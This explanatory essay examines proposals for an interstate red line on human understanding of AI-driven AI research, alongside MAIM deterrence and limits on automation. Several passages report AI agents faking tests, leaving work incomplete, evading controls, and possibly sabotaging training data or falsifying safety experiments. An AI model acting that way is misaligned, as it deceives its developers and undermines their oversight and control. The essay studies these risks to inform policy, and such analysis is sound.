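# Human Understanding of AI-Built AI as an Interstate Red Line

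## What a red line on human understanding would mean

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now use their AI models to do much of the work of building the next ones, including writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Some researchers want this work to stop wherever people no longer understand what it produces. A red line on human understanding would make this a limit between states, so a government whose laboratories kept building past that point could expect other governments to react.

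Here, the people responsible for a piece of research understand it if they can explain, without help from an AI system, what it does, why they did it and how it can fail. No state is publicly known to have adopted a red line on human understanding. There are a handful of proposals, but most are written for companies and regulators and include little about dealings between governments.

### How companies make a new model

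A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. A training run sets the parameters automatically, adjusting them little by little until the model predicts its training text well. The run can take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

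Most of the research goes into deciding what the full-size training run should look like. Suppose a researcher suspects that duplicated web pages in the training text are making the model worse at mathematics, and her idea is to filter them out. She writes the code for the filter and runs it over the text to produce a cleaner set of data. Then she trains two small models, one on each version of the text, and compares their scores. If the filter helps, it joins hundreds of other changes in the recipe for the full-size run. After that run, the company tests what the model can do and whether it misbehaves, and somebody decides whether to release it. By then the company may already have been using the model for some time. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, companies often use new models for their own AI research before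 releasing them to the public.

AI systems take part in nearly all of these steps and have advanced furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own development work, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code newly merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Only Anthropic can check this figure, but the company has reasons to call it conservative, because its attribution method has gaps and the lines it does not credit to Claude include files that other software generated.

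Claude also does well at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training runs.

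People's clearest remaining lead over AI is in choosing what to work on. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also reviewed 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A separate copy of Claude judged the results and preferred the newest model's suggestion 64% of the time. On another set of moments, where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude does not find a problem, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement in any area the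 company measured.

How much all this speeds up AI progress is disputed. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, reports that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The post also relays doubts about this conclusion, noting that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on chips was growing faster still. Experts at the workshop behind the CSET report had already disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off, and the report warns that new data may not settle the matter.

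### The parts of a red line

A red line between states is a limit that they have declared or tacitly recognised and that brings a response when crossed. Besides the limit and the response, it needs an indicator that shows when the limit is near or crossed, and an observer who can read the indicator.

Suppose two states agree to keep no more than a certain number of missile silos. That number is the limit, the indicator is the count of silos in satellite photographs, the observers are the other side's analysts, and the response might be a protest or more silos. This is an easy case because the count comes close to measuring the number of silos directly.

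Human understanding is a hard case for a red line because what people know cannot be observed directly, so the limit needs an indirect indicator. One possible indicator is review coverage, the share of changes that a person other than the author has reviewed. But a laboratory might score well on it while its reviewers skim, or badly while a few experts fully understand the work. Another possible indicator is the result of an examination. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a comprehension audit, in which independent examiners question the people responsible for a piece of research and the work stops if those people cannot explain it. The choice of observer matters just as much, because an auditor inside the company can ask questions that a foreign intelligence service cannot.

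Anthropic, writing about a pause in AI development that several countries would keep together, adds that the parties must agree in advance on what would lift the pause and who decides when they disagree about the facts. Both requirements apply equally to a red line. Anthropic also notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Even people who want a limit have not settled what it should be. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

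Governments have so far produced talks and general statements. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 28 September a group of heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel responded for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), which demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Three civil-society groups had asked for such limits a few days earlier, during the UN General Assembly, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

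The closest thing to an agreed red line concerns military AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The agreement does not cover AI research, and requiring humans to take part in a decision is a weaker demand than requiring them to understand it.

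### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is most detailed on how states would respond to a violation. It calls its idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that races to build AI far stronger than anyone else's could lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait, and a state that knows this has reason not to try. The argument depends on sabotage being easier than defence. The paper notes that data centres above ground have no protection against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground would take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and insiders.

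Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. The lowest rung is spying on a developer's communications and staff, followed by covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, but this is a prediction about how governments would behave. The closest precedent they offer is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which targeted a nuclear programme rather than AI.

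*Superintelligence Strategy* is vague about what would lead a state to escalate. It refers to "destabilizing" projects and to a rival that comes to believe a project poses an unacceptable risk, and it treats defining escalation thresholds as a problem with no tidy technical solution. The clearest candidate for a trigger is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous research in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation. The paper imagines 10,000 copies of one capable AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, ten years of progress would take one year. The paper distinguishes this from today's AI-assisted research. A red line on understanding would fall somewhere between the two, where people still give the instructions and sign off the results but follow less and less of the work.

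### Oversight, and how it can fall behind

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written work for errors. A manager who approves changes she cannot follow lacks oversight, as does an expert who understands the process but has no power to stop it. A red line on human understanding would not protect control, so a state could comply with it even if a company's leadership ignored what its own experts said.

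Chan and colleagues then separate how much oversight the research needs from how much it gets, and call the difference the oversight gap. Oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, time and tools available, limits how much oversight the research can get. A company with enough capacity may still skip the checks to save money.

A small example with invented numbers shows how human checking can fall behind. Ten engineers write 100 changes a week and check all of them, ten each. The company brings in AI agents, and the number of changes rises to 800 a week. Two engineers leave because the agents do their work. The other eight no longer write code themselves, so they know the codebase less well and manage only eight careful checks a week each. Together they check 64 changes a week, and the other 736 go through without a human check. An eightfold rise is plausible, since Anthropic's typical engineer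 merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but it reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

The example simplifies by assuming that a person must review every change. Chan and colleagues don't say how much oversight is enough, because people weigh safety against speed and cost differently. They track changes in the need for oversight instead of its absolute level. That works for research, but a red line has to be set at a particular level. Chan and colleagues also list ways automation could narrow the gap. AI agents leave full logs of their work, they may come to make fewer mistakes than people, and other AI systems can help check the work, though whether such checks could replace human understanding is a separate dispute.

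### Four things a person might understand

In the earlier example of the filter for duplicated web pages, suppose that an AI agent had the idea, wrote the filter and ran the comparison. A person could understand, or fail to understand, four things about it.

One is what the code does, meaning which pages the filter deletes and which it keeps. A competent programmer with enough time can find this out by reading the code, though fewer seem to do so. Bodkin and his co-authors quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code any more.

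Another thing to understand is the experiment and its result, which means knowing why the result is credible. Someone can know every line of the filter's code without knowing that the agent ran the comparison five times and reported the best score, or that some of the test questions were in the training text.

The training recipe is larger than either. Understanding it means knowing how the filter interacts with hundreds of other changes, which of them depend on one another, and why the team settled on this combination. Even in a well-run laboratory, there may be no one who knows all of this. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and would be satisfied if, for every important aspect of a piece of work, at least one of the people responsible could answer questions about it. A recipe could meet that standard by having an expert for every part, even if nobody could explain the combination.

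The last item is the inner workings of the trained model, the calculations among its parameters that produce a correct or false proof. People have never fully understood these, because training sets the parameters and reading them does not reveal what they do. This would be true even if people wrote all the code. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, write that a system's behaviour is not "legible (yet)" from its program code and parameters. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have explained parts of some models, but no full account of a leading model exists.

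If states required full understanding of a model's inner workings, every leading laboratory would already be in breach, and would have been even when people wrote all the code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore ask for thorough understanding of a contribution's design, its software's behaviour and the process that led to it, and for good familiarity with its findings. Their standard does not require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or to know more about deep learning than the industry in general does. Using the industry's knowledge as a benchmark could cause trouble in an agreement between states, because that knowledge will change and may differ from one country to another.

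### Automation or understanding

The main dispute is whether a red line should be about understanding at all, because the amount of research that AI systems do doesn't determine how much people understand. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research on an index the company published in September 2026, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work in this way without understanding it.

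A red line on human understanding could stop different laboratories than a limit on automation would. One laboratory might have AI systems write 95% of its code but hold back each change until someone on its staff can explain it. Another might have them write half its code, with nobody reading that half. A limit of, say, 75% automation would stop only the first laboratory, while a line on understanding would stop only the second. People who favour the understanding line think the second laboratory is the dangerous one. People who prefer to limit automation, or the computing power behind it, can answer that a rival government has some hope of estimating those from outside, but very little of finding out what a laboratory's engineers could explain.

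## The case for a line at the point where people stop understanding

The case for this line begins with a statement that Chinese and Western scientists have already signed. A group of them met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks from AI. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, one of which prohibits an AI system from copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers an AI system that creates new systems as capable as itself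 or more capable.

Another of the five lines forbids AI systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. So the scientists were already worried about what people know, at least when an AI system causes the misunderstanding. They also put the burden of proof on developers. If the same rule applied to human understanding, a company would have to show that its staff understand their work, and outsiders would not have to prove that the staff don't.

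### Why approval needs understanding

The statement does not define approval. Suppose an AI agent proposes 700 changes to a training recipe in one week, and an engineer clicks "approve" on all of them without understanding any. She has given explicit human approval 700 times. Bodkin and colleagues regard such approval as meaningless, and conclude that a laboratory complies with the Beijing sentence only if its people understand what they approve.

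Approval protects people only if the approver would refuse a bad proposal, and to refuse it for the right reason, she has to be able to tell that it is bad. If she can't, she will approve good and bad changes alike, and the agent might as well not need her approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists three requirements for overseers: having the relevant information, noticing what matters in it and interpreting it correctly. The engineer with 700 changes has all the information she needs but no time to examine it.

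A researcher who doesn't understand a change might still refuse a bad one on other grounds, such as a failed test, so her approval can do some good. But AI agents sometimes fake the tests. Bodkin and colleagues cite work on agents that did this, left a job incomplete, or got around the controls on them, and they argue that a researcher who doesn't know what an agent produced is less likely to notice.

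They also think AI will produce more work than people can check long before it produces work too difficult for them to understand. A competent engineer could follow much of today's AI-written code if she had the time, though researchers have worried for years about AI output too advanced for any expert to judge. A red line on understanding is easier to defend when the problem is quantity, because a company could comply by slowing its agents down or by having more people read their work. If nobody could understand the output however long they took, the line would amount to a ban.

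Such a line would also apply earlier than most safety rules. A mistake in research code can end up inside a trained model, where tests may not reveal it and removing it means retraining the model. Rules that take effect when a company releases a model come too late to keep the mistake out.

### What Western and Chinese researchers have recommended

The Beijing scientists had left the criteria for meaningful approval unclear, and Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out to fill that gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. Its co-authors include people from Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, and from Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab in China.

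Clymer and colleagues' first recommendation is that leading AI companies should thoroughly understand the "safety-critical details" of how they train their systems, test them and establish that they are safe. Those details include the training process, the design of safeguards and the experiments that measure risk. Clymer and colleagues want developers to know the facts and also to "fully understand them".

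The paper's main reason is the risk of sabotage. An AI agent whose goals differ from its developers' could plant dangerous material in training data it generates, or falsify a safety experiment. If it grades another model's behaviour, it could leave harmful answers out of its report. People who understand their own data and experiments have some chance of catching such sabotage. For the same reason, the paper advises companies against letting AI systems assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling case for trusting those systems.

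The paper does not propose a red line between states. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the thresholds are not binding. The threshold for this recommendation is also based on automation rather than understanding. Companies should meet it by the time AI agents automate most of their internal research, and the indicators the paper suggests watching are all signs of automation, such as the volume of code that agents write and how helpful technical staff find them. Clymer and colleagues evidently believe that human understanding is worth protecting, but they offer no way of telling when it has been lost. Any disclosure of dangers they recommend would go to a company's home government, not to a foreign one.

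### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come closer to describing a limit. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least that a person in a given role must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does it. They call oversight below that level "empty oversight", in which the person still signs things off but couldn't step in if something went wrong.

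The threshold has three parts, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. First, the engineer whose AI agent wrote a filter for duplicated web pages must be able to check the agent's claims, for example by spotting that the mathematics questions it cites as evidence of better scores were also in the training text. Second, she must be able to reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure. If the next model is bad at quoting poetry, she must be able to trace the problem to the filter, which deleted every poem that appeared on more than one site. Third, she must know when to stop, for example by halting the run because nobody has tried the filter on languages other than English.

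Lin and colleagues want institutions to test these abilities without AI help, since an engineer who can explain her work only with an AI summary won't be able to explain it correctly when the summary is wrong. For example, they suggest testing software engineers by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. They set no limit on automation. A programmer may forget her programming language's syntax, as long as she can still reason about what the code must always do and how it might fail.

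The most worrying claim is that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While the AI system works well, it makes up for what people have forgotten, so tests pass and the staff look competent. Then something unusual happens and nobody can work out what went wrong. If this is right, a laboratory could look normal to a rival state, and to its own managers, until the day of the failure.

But the evidence for a sharp threshold is thin. The paper is an argument with references to other research. Its curve of declining understanding is a diagram that isn't based on data, and it gives no measured threshold for any job. Lin and colleagues say the idea is not a regulatory proposal. Because the threshold depends on the field and the role, two governments could not simply copy a number from the paper into an agreement.

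### Evidence that understanding fades

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how help from an AI system affects people's understanding. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

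Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs with Trio. The first was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that was capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

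The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as 17%, or two grade points. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the assistant had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). The gap was widest on debugging questions, and debugging is the skill people need most to catch an AI system's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to the errors that people without the assistant ran into and had to fix themselves. The assistant didn't make people reliably faster, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

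They also watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four participants just had it write the code, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86% and took only a few minutes longer. This is the study's most interesting result for supporters of a line on understanding, because the assistant wrote the code in both cases and only the understanding differed. But it rests on six people, who chose how to work, so the two who asked questions may already have been better or more curious programmers.

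The experiment has clear limits as evidence about AI laboratories. It measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, not how experts lose a skill over several years. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, whereas laboratories now use agents that work for hours on their own. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, since people no longer have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this. Testing people without AI may also be difficult. In one of their early trials, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and about 25% did so in the next, despite stricter instructions.

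For the longer term, the main source is a review by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over at the hardest moments. The review describes users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. It also cites research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it had passed its tests.

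The review also describes a possible loop, in which careless approvals today could shape future agents because developers train AI systems on human feedback. This is conjecture, and the review draws heavily on work outside AI research, including a study of essay writing. It recommends interfaces that make people stop and think, rotating staff before they tire, and practice to maintain skills. These remedies are milder than a red line, and a reader could accept all of the evidence and still prefer them to a halt.

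People inside the laboratories describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, as writing that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee says of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The news site Hvylya ran its report of an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under a headline that nobody really edits code any more.

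These are a few people at companies that employ thousands, and those who speak up may be the most worried. Selsam's remark comes from a personal statement about AI risk. People can also understand code they haven't read, just as an architect can explain a building without having inspected every weld. But Selsam writes about losing an ability, and the Anthropic employee couldn't say why things had broken. There is also some evidence of company practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite a document by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on the steps organisations go through in adopting AI. He places Anthropic at a step where people manage agents only by exception, and sees it moving towards one where Claude starts most of the agents itself. Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the work.

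Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, relays a story about a team of students who, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes to their software without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but their coach found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The students discovered this because their work stalled, but a laboratory with capable agents might not, since the agents could keep changing code that nobody understood.

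### Two laboratories

Alder and Birch are two invented laboratories. Alder has 60 researchers, and its AI agents could produce 2,000 changes a week. But Alder accepts a change only once someone on the staff can explain it without AI help. Each researcher can do this for five changes a week, so Alder accepts 300. Agents wrote 270 of those, so Alder's work is 90% automated.

Birch accepts 100 changes a week, 70 written by its staff and 30 by agents. The staff can explain all but one of the agents' changes, and that one alters the reward, which is the score a program gives each of the model's answers in the later stages of training. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the reward determines what the model learns to do. An agent proposed a new scoring formula with several extra terms, a small test model did better on every benchmark, and Birch used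 the formula in its full-size training run. Nobody there can say what the extra terms reward. They may train the model to reason carefully, or only to write answers that look careful to an automated grader.

A 50% limit on automation would stop only Alder, while a line on human understanding would stop only Birch. Supporters of a line on understanding worry more about Birch, because it is training a powerful model towards an aim that none of its staff could state.

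Birch would not have to explain everything about its model. If the staff knew what the formula rewarded but not why the trained model had also improved at chemistry, they would still meet the standard that Bodkin and colleagues propose for their comprehension audits. But Birch's staff understand 99 of every 100 changes, so a line that required them to understand, say, 95% would miss the problem. The line works in this example only if it applies to the changes that matter most, as a line based on Clymer and colleagues' "safety-critical details" would. Governments would then have to agree on what belongs in that category. The reward obviously does, but it is harder to say whether a filter for duplicated web pages does.

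Copying that paper's structure would produce an odd result here. Its recommendation on understanding takes effect as a company automates most of its research, so the duty would fall on Alder first and might not apply to Birch for some time.

Under its rule, Alder accepts 300 changes when it could have had 2,000. Supporters see this as a merit because it lets AI development move only as fast as people can learn. But Alder may not be able to keep following the rule. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, researchers who write only one change in ten will gradually become worse at explaining the other nine, and a high level of automation today would be an early warning of lost understanding later.

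### Why rivals might both want the line

Loss of control is the reason usually given for a government in Beijing to care whether engineers in California understand their reward formula. It means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built it and they can't stop it. The developer's own country would probably suffer first, but a system able to copy itself between computer networks would not stay there. The scientists at the Beijing meeting drew a parallel with the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments helped to avert nuclear catastrophe.

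A red line on understanding has an advantage over most arms limits, which require a state to give up something it wants. A government that believed in the danger would not want a model its own experts couldn't explain, whatever its rival did.

How much a mutual line would add depends on how likely each government thinks an accident is. Suppose that a country that skips the work of understanding gains a lead worth 10 points, its rival loses 10, and both would lose 1,000 in an accident. If both governments think each programme that skips this work has a 5% chance of causing an accident, they will expect a country that skips it to gain 10 points but lose 50 on average, so both will do the work without an agreement.

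Now suppose that the chance is only 0.5%. A country that skips the work while its rival does it gains 10 and expects to lose 5, for a net gain of 5. If both skip it, neither gains a lead and each expects to lose 10 from the two programmes together. Each country does better by skipping the work whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both did it. A mutual red line could help, provided each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears whenever the danger is too small to deter one country alone and large enough to matter to both.

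Chinese and Western scientists have repeatedly agreed that the danger is shared. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* recommends clear red lines that, if crossed, would require immediately shutting down the AI system and all its copies. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing red lines.

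There is less evidence about governments' views. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the Beijing meeting and that the officials were enthusiastic, though this did not commit their government to anything. A later IDAIS declaration, signed in London, called on states to recognise a common threat, but that threat was the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Governments can probably agree on that threat more easily, since no government has to admit that its own laboratories might lose control of what they build.

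Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for mutual sabotage responds to two dangers, loss of control and domination by a state that keeps its AI under control. A line on human understanding does little about the second. If Alder's researchers could explain every step of a programme that was pulling far ahead of the rest of the world, a rival government would have less reason to fear an accident, but it would still have as much reason to fear that Alder would dominate it.

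## The case for a line on automation or computing power instead

A red line on human understanding does little for a government that fears domination by a rival and cares most about how fast the rival's AI is improving. People who think mainly about competition between states would therefore limit something else. Some would limit the share of AI research that AI systems do, and others would limit the computing power used in that research or what the finished models can do.

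### Speed and dominance

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, that a country that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including defences good enough to make its rivals' nuclear missiles useless. Those rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use its AI peacefully. The paper gives the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

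An explanation wouldn't reassure Russia either, because a model that American researchers understood would be more likely to do what Washington wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Washington would presumably have been no less worried if it had learned that Chinese physicists understood their bomb.

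Speed matters because it can turn a small lead into a large one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and they doubt that either could gain a decisive advantage. But if the leader were six months ahead and then automated its research and moved ten times as fast, it would make five years of progress at the old rate in the next six months. Its rival would make six months' worth, so the lead would grow from six months to five years.

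Nobody knows whether a tenfold speed-up is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on what the companies expect. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Both men run companies whose value depends on such expectations, so their statements are weak evidence about what will happen, though better evidence about what foreign governments will believe. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

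They would therefore threaten sabotage over an intelligence recursion, whether or not anyone understood it. In practice, a line on recursion overlaps a good deal with a line on human understanding. Hendrycks and Khoja describe human oversight during a recursion as "minimal", and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the recursion might outpace human comprehension. A laboratory that started one would almost certainly have crossed a line on understanding already, because people can't follow ten years of research in one year.

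The positions differ more in other cases. A line on recursion would miss a laboratory like Birch in the earlier example, because it does little automated research. Neither line would stop a country that pulled far ahead by using a well-understood recipe and many more chips than anyone else.

A line at a recursion may also come too late. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. They add that if states could inspect each other's projects, they could agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins. Loss of human understanding could be one of those lines, although Hendrycks and Khoja don't suggest it.

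### How companies measure automation

A line on automation needs a scale. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and gives each a level from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | What the AI system does |
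|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up or polishing text, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
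| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

An engineer who designs a filter for duplicated web pages and has an agent write much of the code is at level 3. If she only asks the agent to find out whether duplicated pages are making the model worse at mathematics, and approves its report, she is at level 4. The levels describe who does the work, so she is at level 4 whether or not she understood the report.

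Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and does not know which tasks AI would have to take over before research sped up sharply. Some tasks may not matter. For instance, AI systems might never need to write a memo for their colleagues if they can communicate in other ways.

Anthropic's index uses "leads" in much the same sense. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a foreign government would have to trust ratings made by the product being rated. The share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If it rose by as much again in the following six months, it would reach about half by February 2027. Two readings don't establish a trend, but they suggest that the share could go from comfortable to alarming while diplomats were still discussing it.

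OpenAI uses a job title as a benchmark for its progress in automating research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A rival could read this announcement as a sign that OpenAI was close to recursion or still some way off.

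Clymer and his co-authors suggest a test that avoids counting tasks. A company has automated most of its research when losing its AI agents would hurt it more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. This is closer to what a rival cares about, how much the company's progress depends on AI, but it requires a guess about a situation that nobody has observed. Suppose a company's engineers and agents produce 1,000 changes a week, and would produce 500 with half the engineers. If all the engineers could write 400 changes a week without agents, losing the agents would cut output by 600, more than the 500 lost with half the engineers, so the company is over the line. If they could write 600, losing the agents would cut output by only 400, and the company is under it. After a year of working with agents, its managers may not know which figure is right.

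The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a more demanding milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The group members' median forecasts for this milestone fall between 2027 and 2030.

### How much automation is too much

None of these measures specifies a level at which the work becomes dangerous. Full automation is the natural choice, and it is what Hendrycks and Khoja mean by a recursion. But Epoch AI notes that a self-reinforcing speed-up could begin well before AI does all the research. A cautious line would have to be lower, and no level below full automation is an obvious choice.

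The share also counts all work equally, which is why the 50% limit in the earlier example stopped Alder but not Birch. Giving important tasks more weight would help, but states would then have to agree on the weights. They might not even start from the same scale. IBTimes UK's *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026) describes a paper in which Chinese researchers set out their own five stages, from upgrades that people direct to systems that refine the methods for improving later models.

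An arbitrary number can still work if both sides keep to it. A limit of a thousand missiles can be useful even though a country does not suddenly become dangerous at that number. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but the threat still seems to deter rivals. Laws also rely on inexact words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja do think a line can be too vague, and they give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example.

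This is a good defence of a line on recursion, but it supports a line on understanding just as well. "The staff must thoroughly understand the work" is no vaguer than "reasonable". If states can accept an inexact limit on automation, they can't reject a limit on understanding only because it is inexact.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about such limits in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split on whether red lines were a good response to it.

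A forecaster at a non-profit described the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a coding benchmark is easy to check, but a company could reach that score with a harmless model, or start a runaway process with a model that had never taken the test. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but hard to measure. One participant said that even a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, could count as a little intelligence that makes AI better.

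Others worried that a line would come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. A researcher at a leading company thought AI might reach whatever threshold people chose and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Five participants clearly preferred transparency, often unprompted. They wanted companies to report how much of their research AI was doing and to let outsiders see more of the models they used internally.

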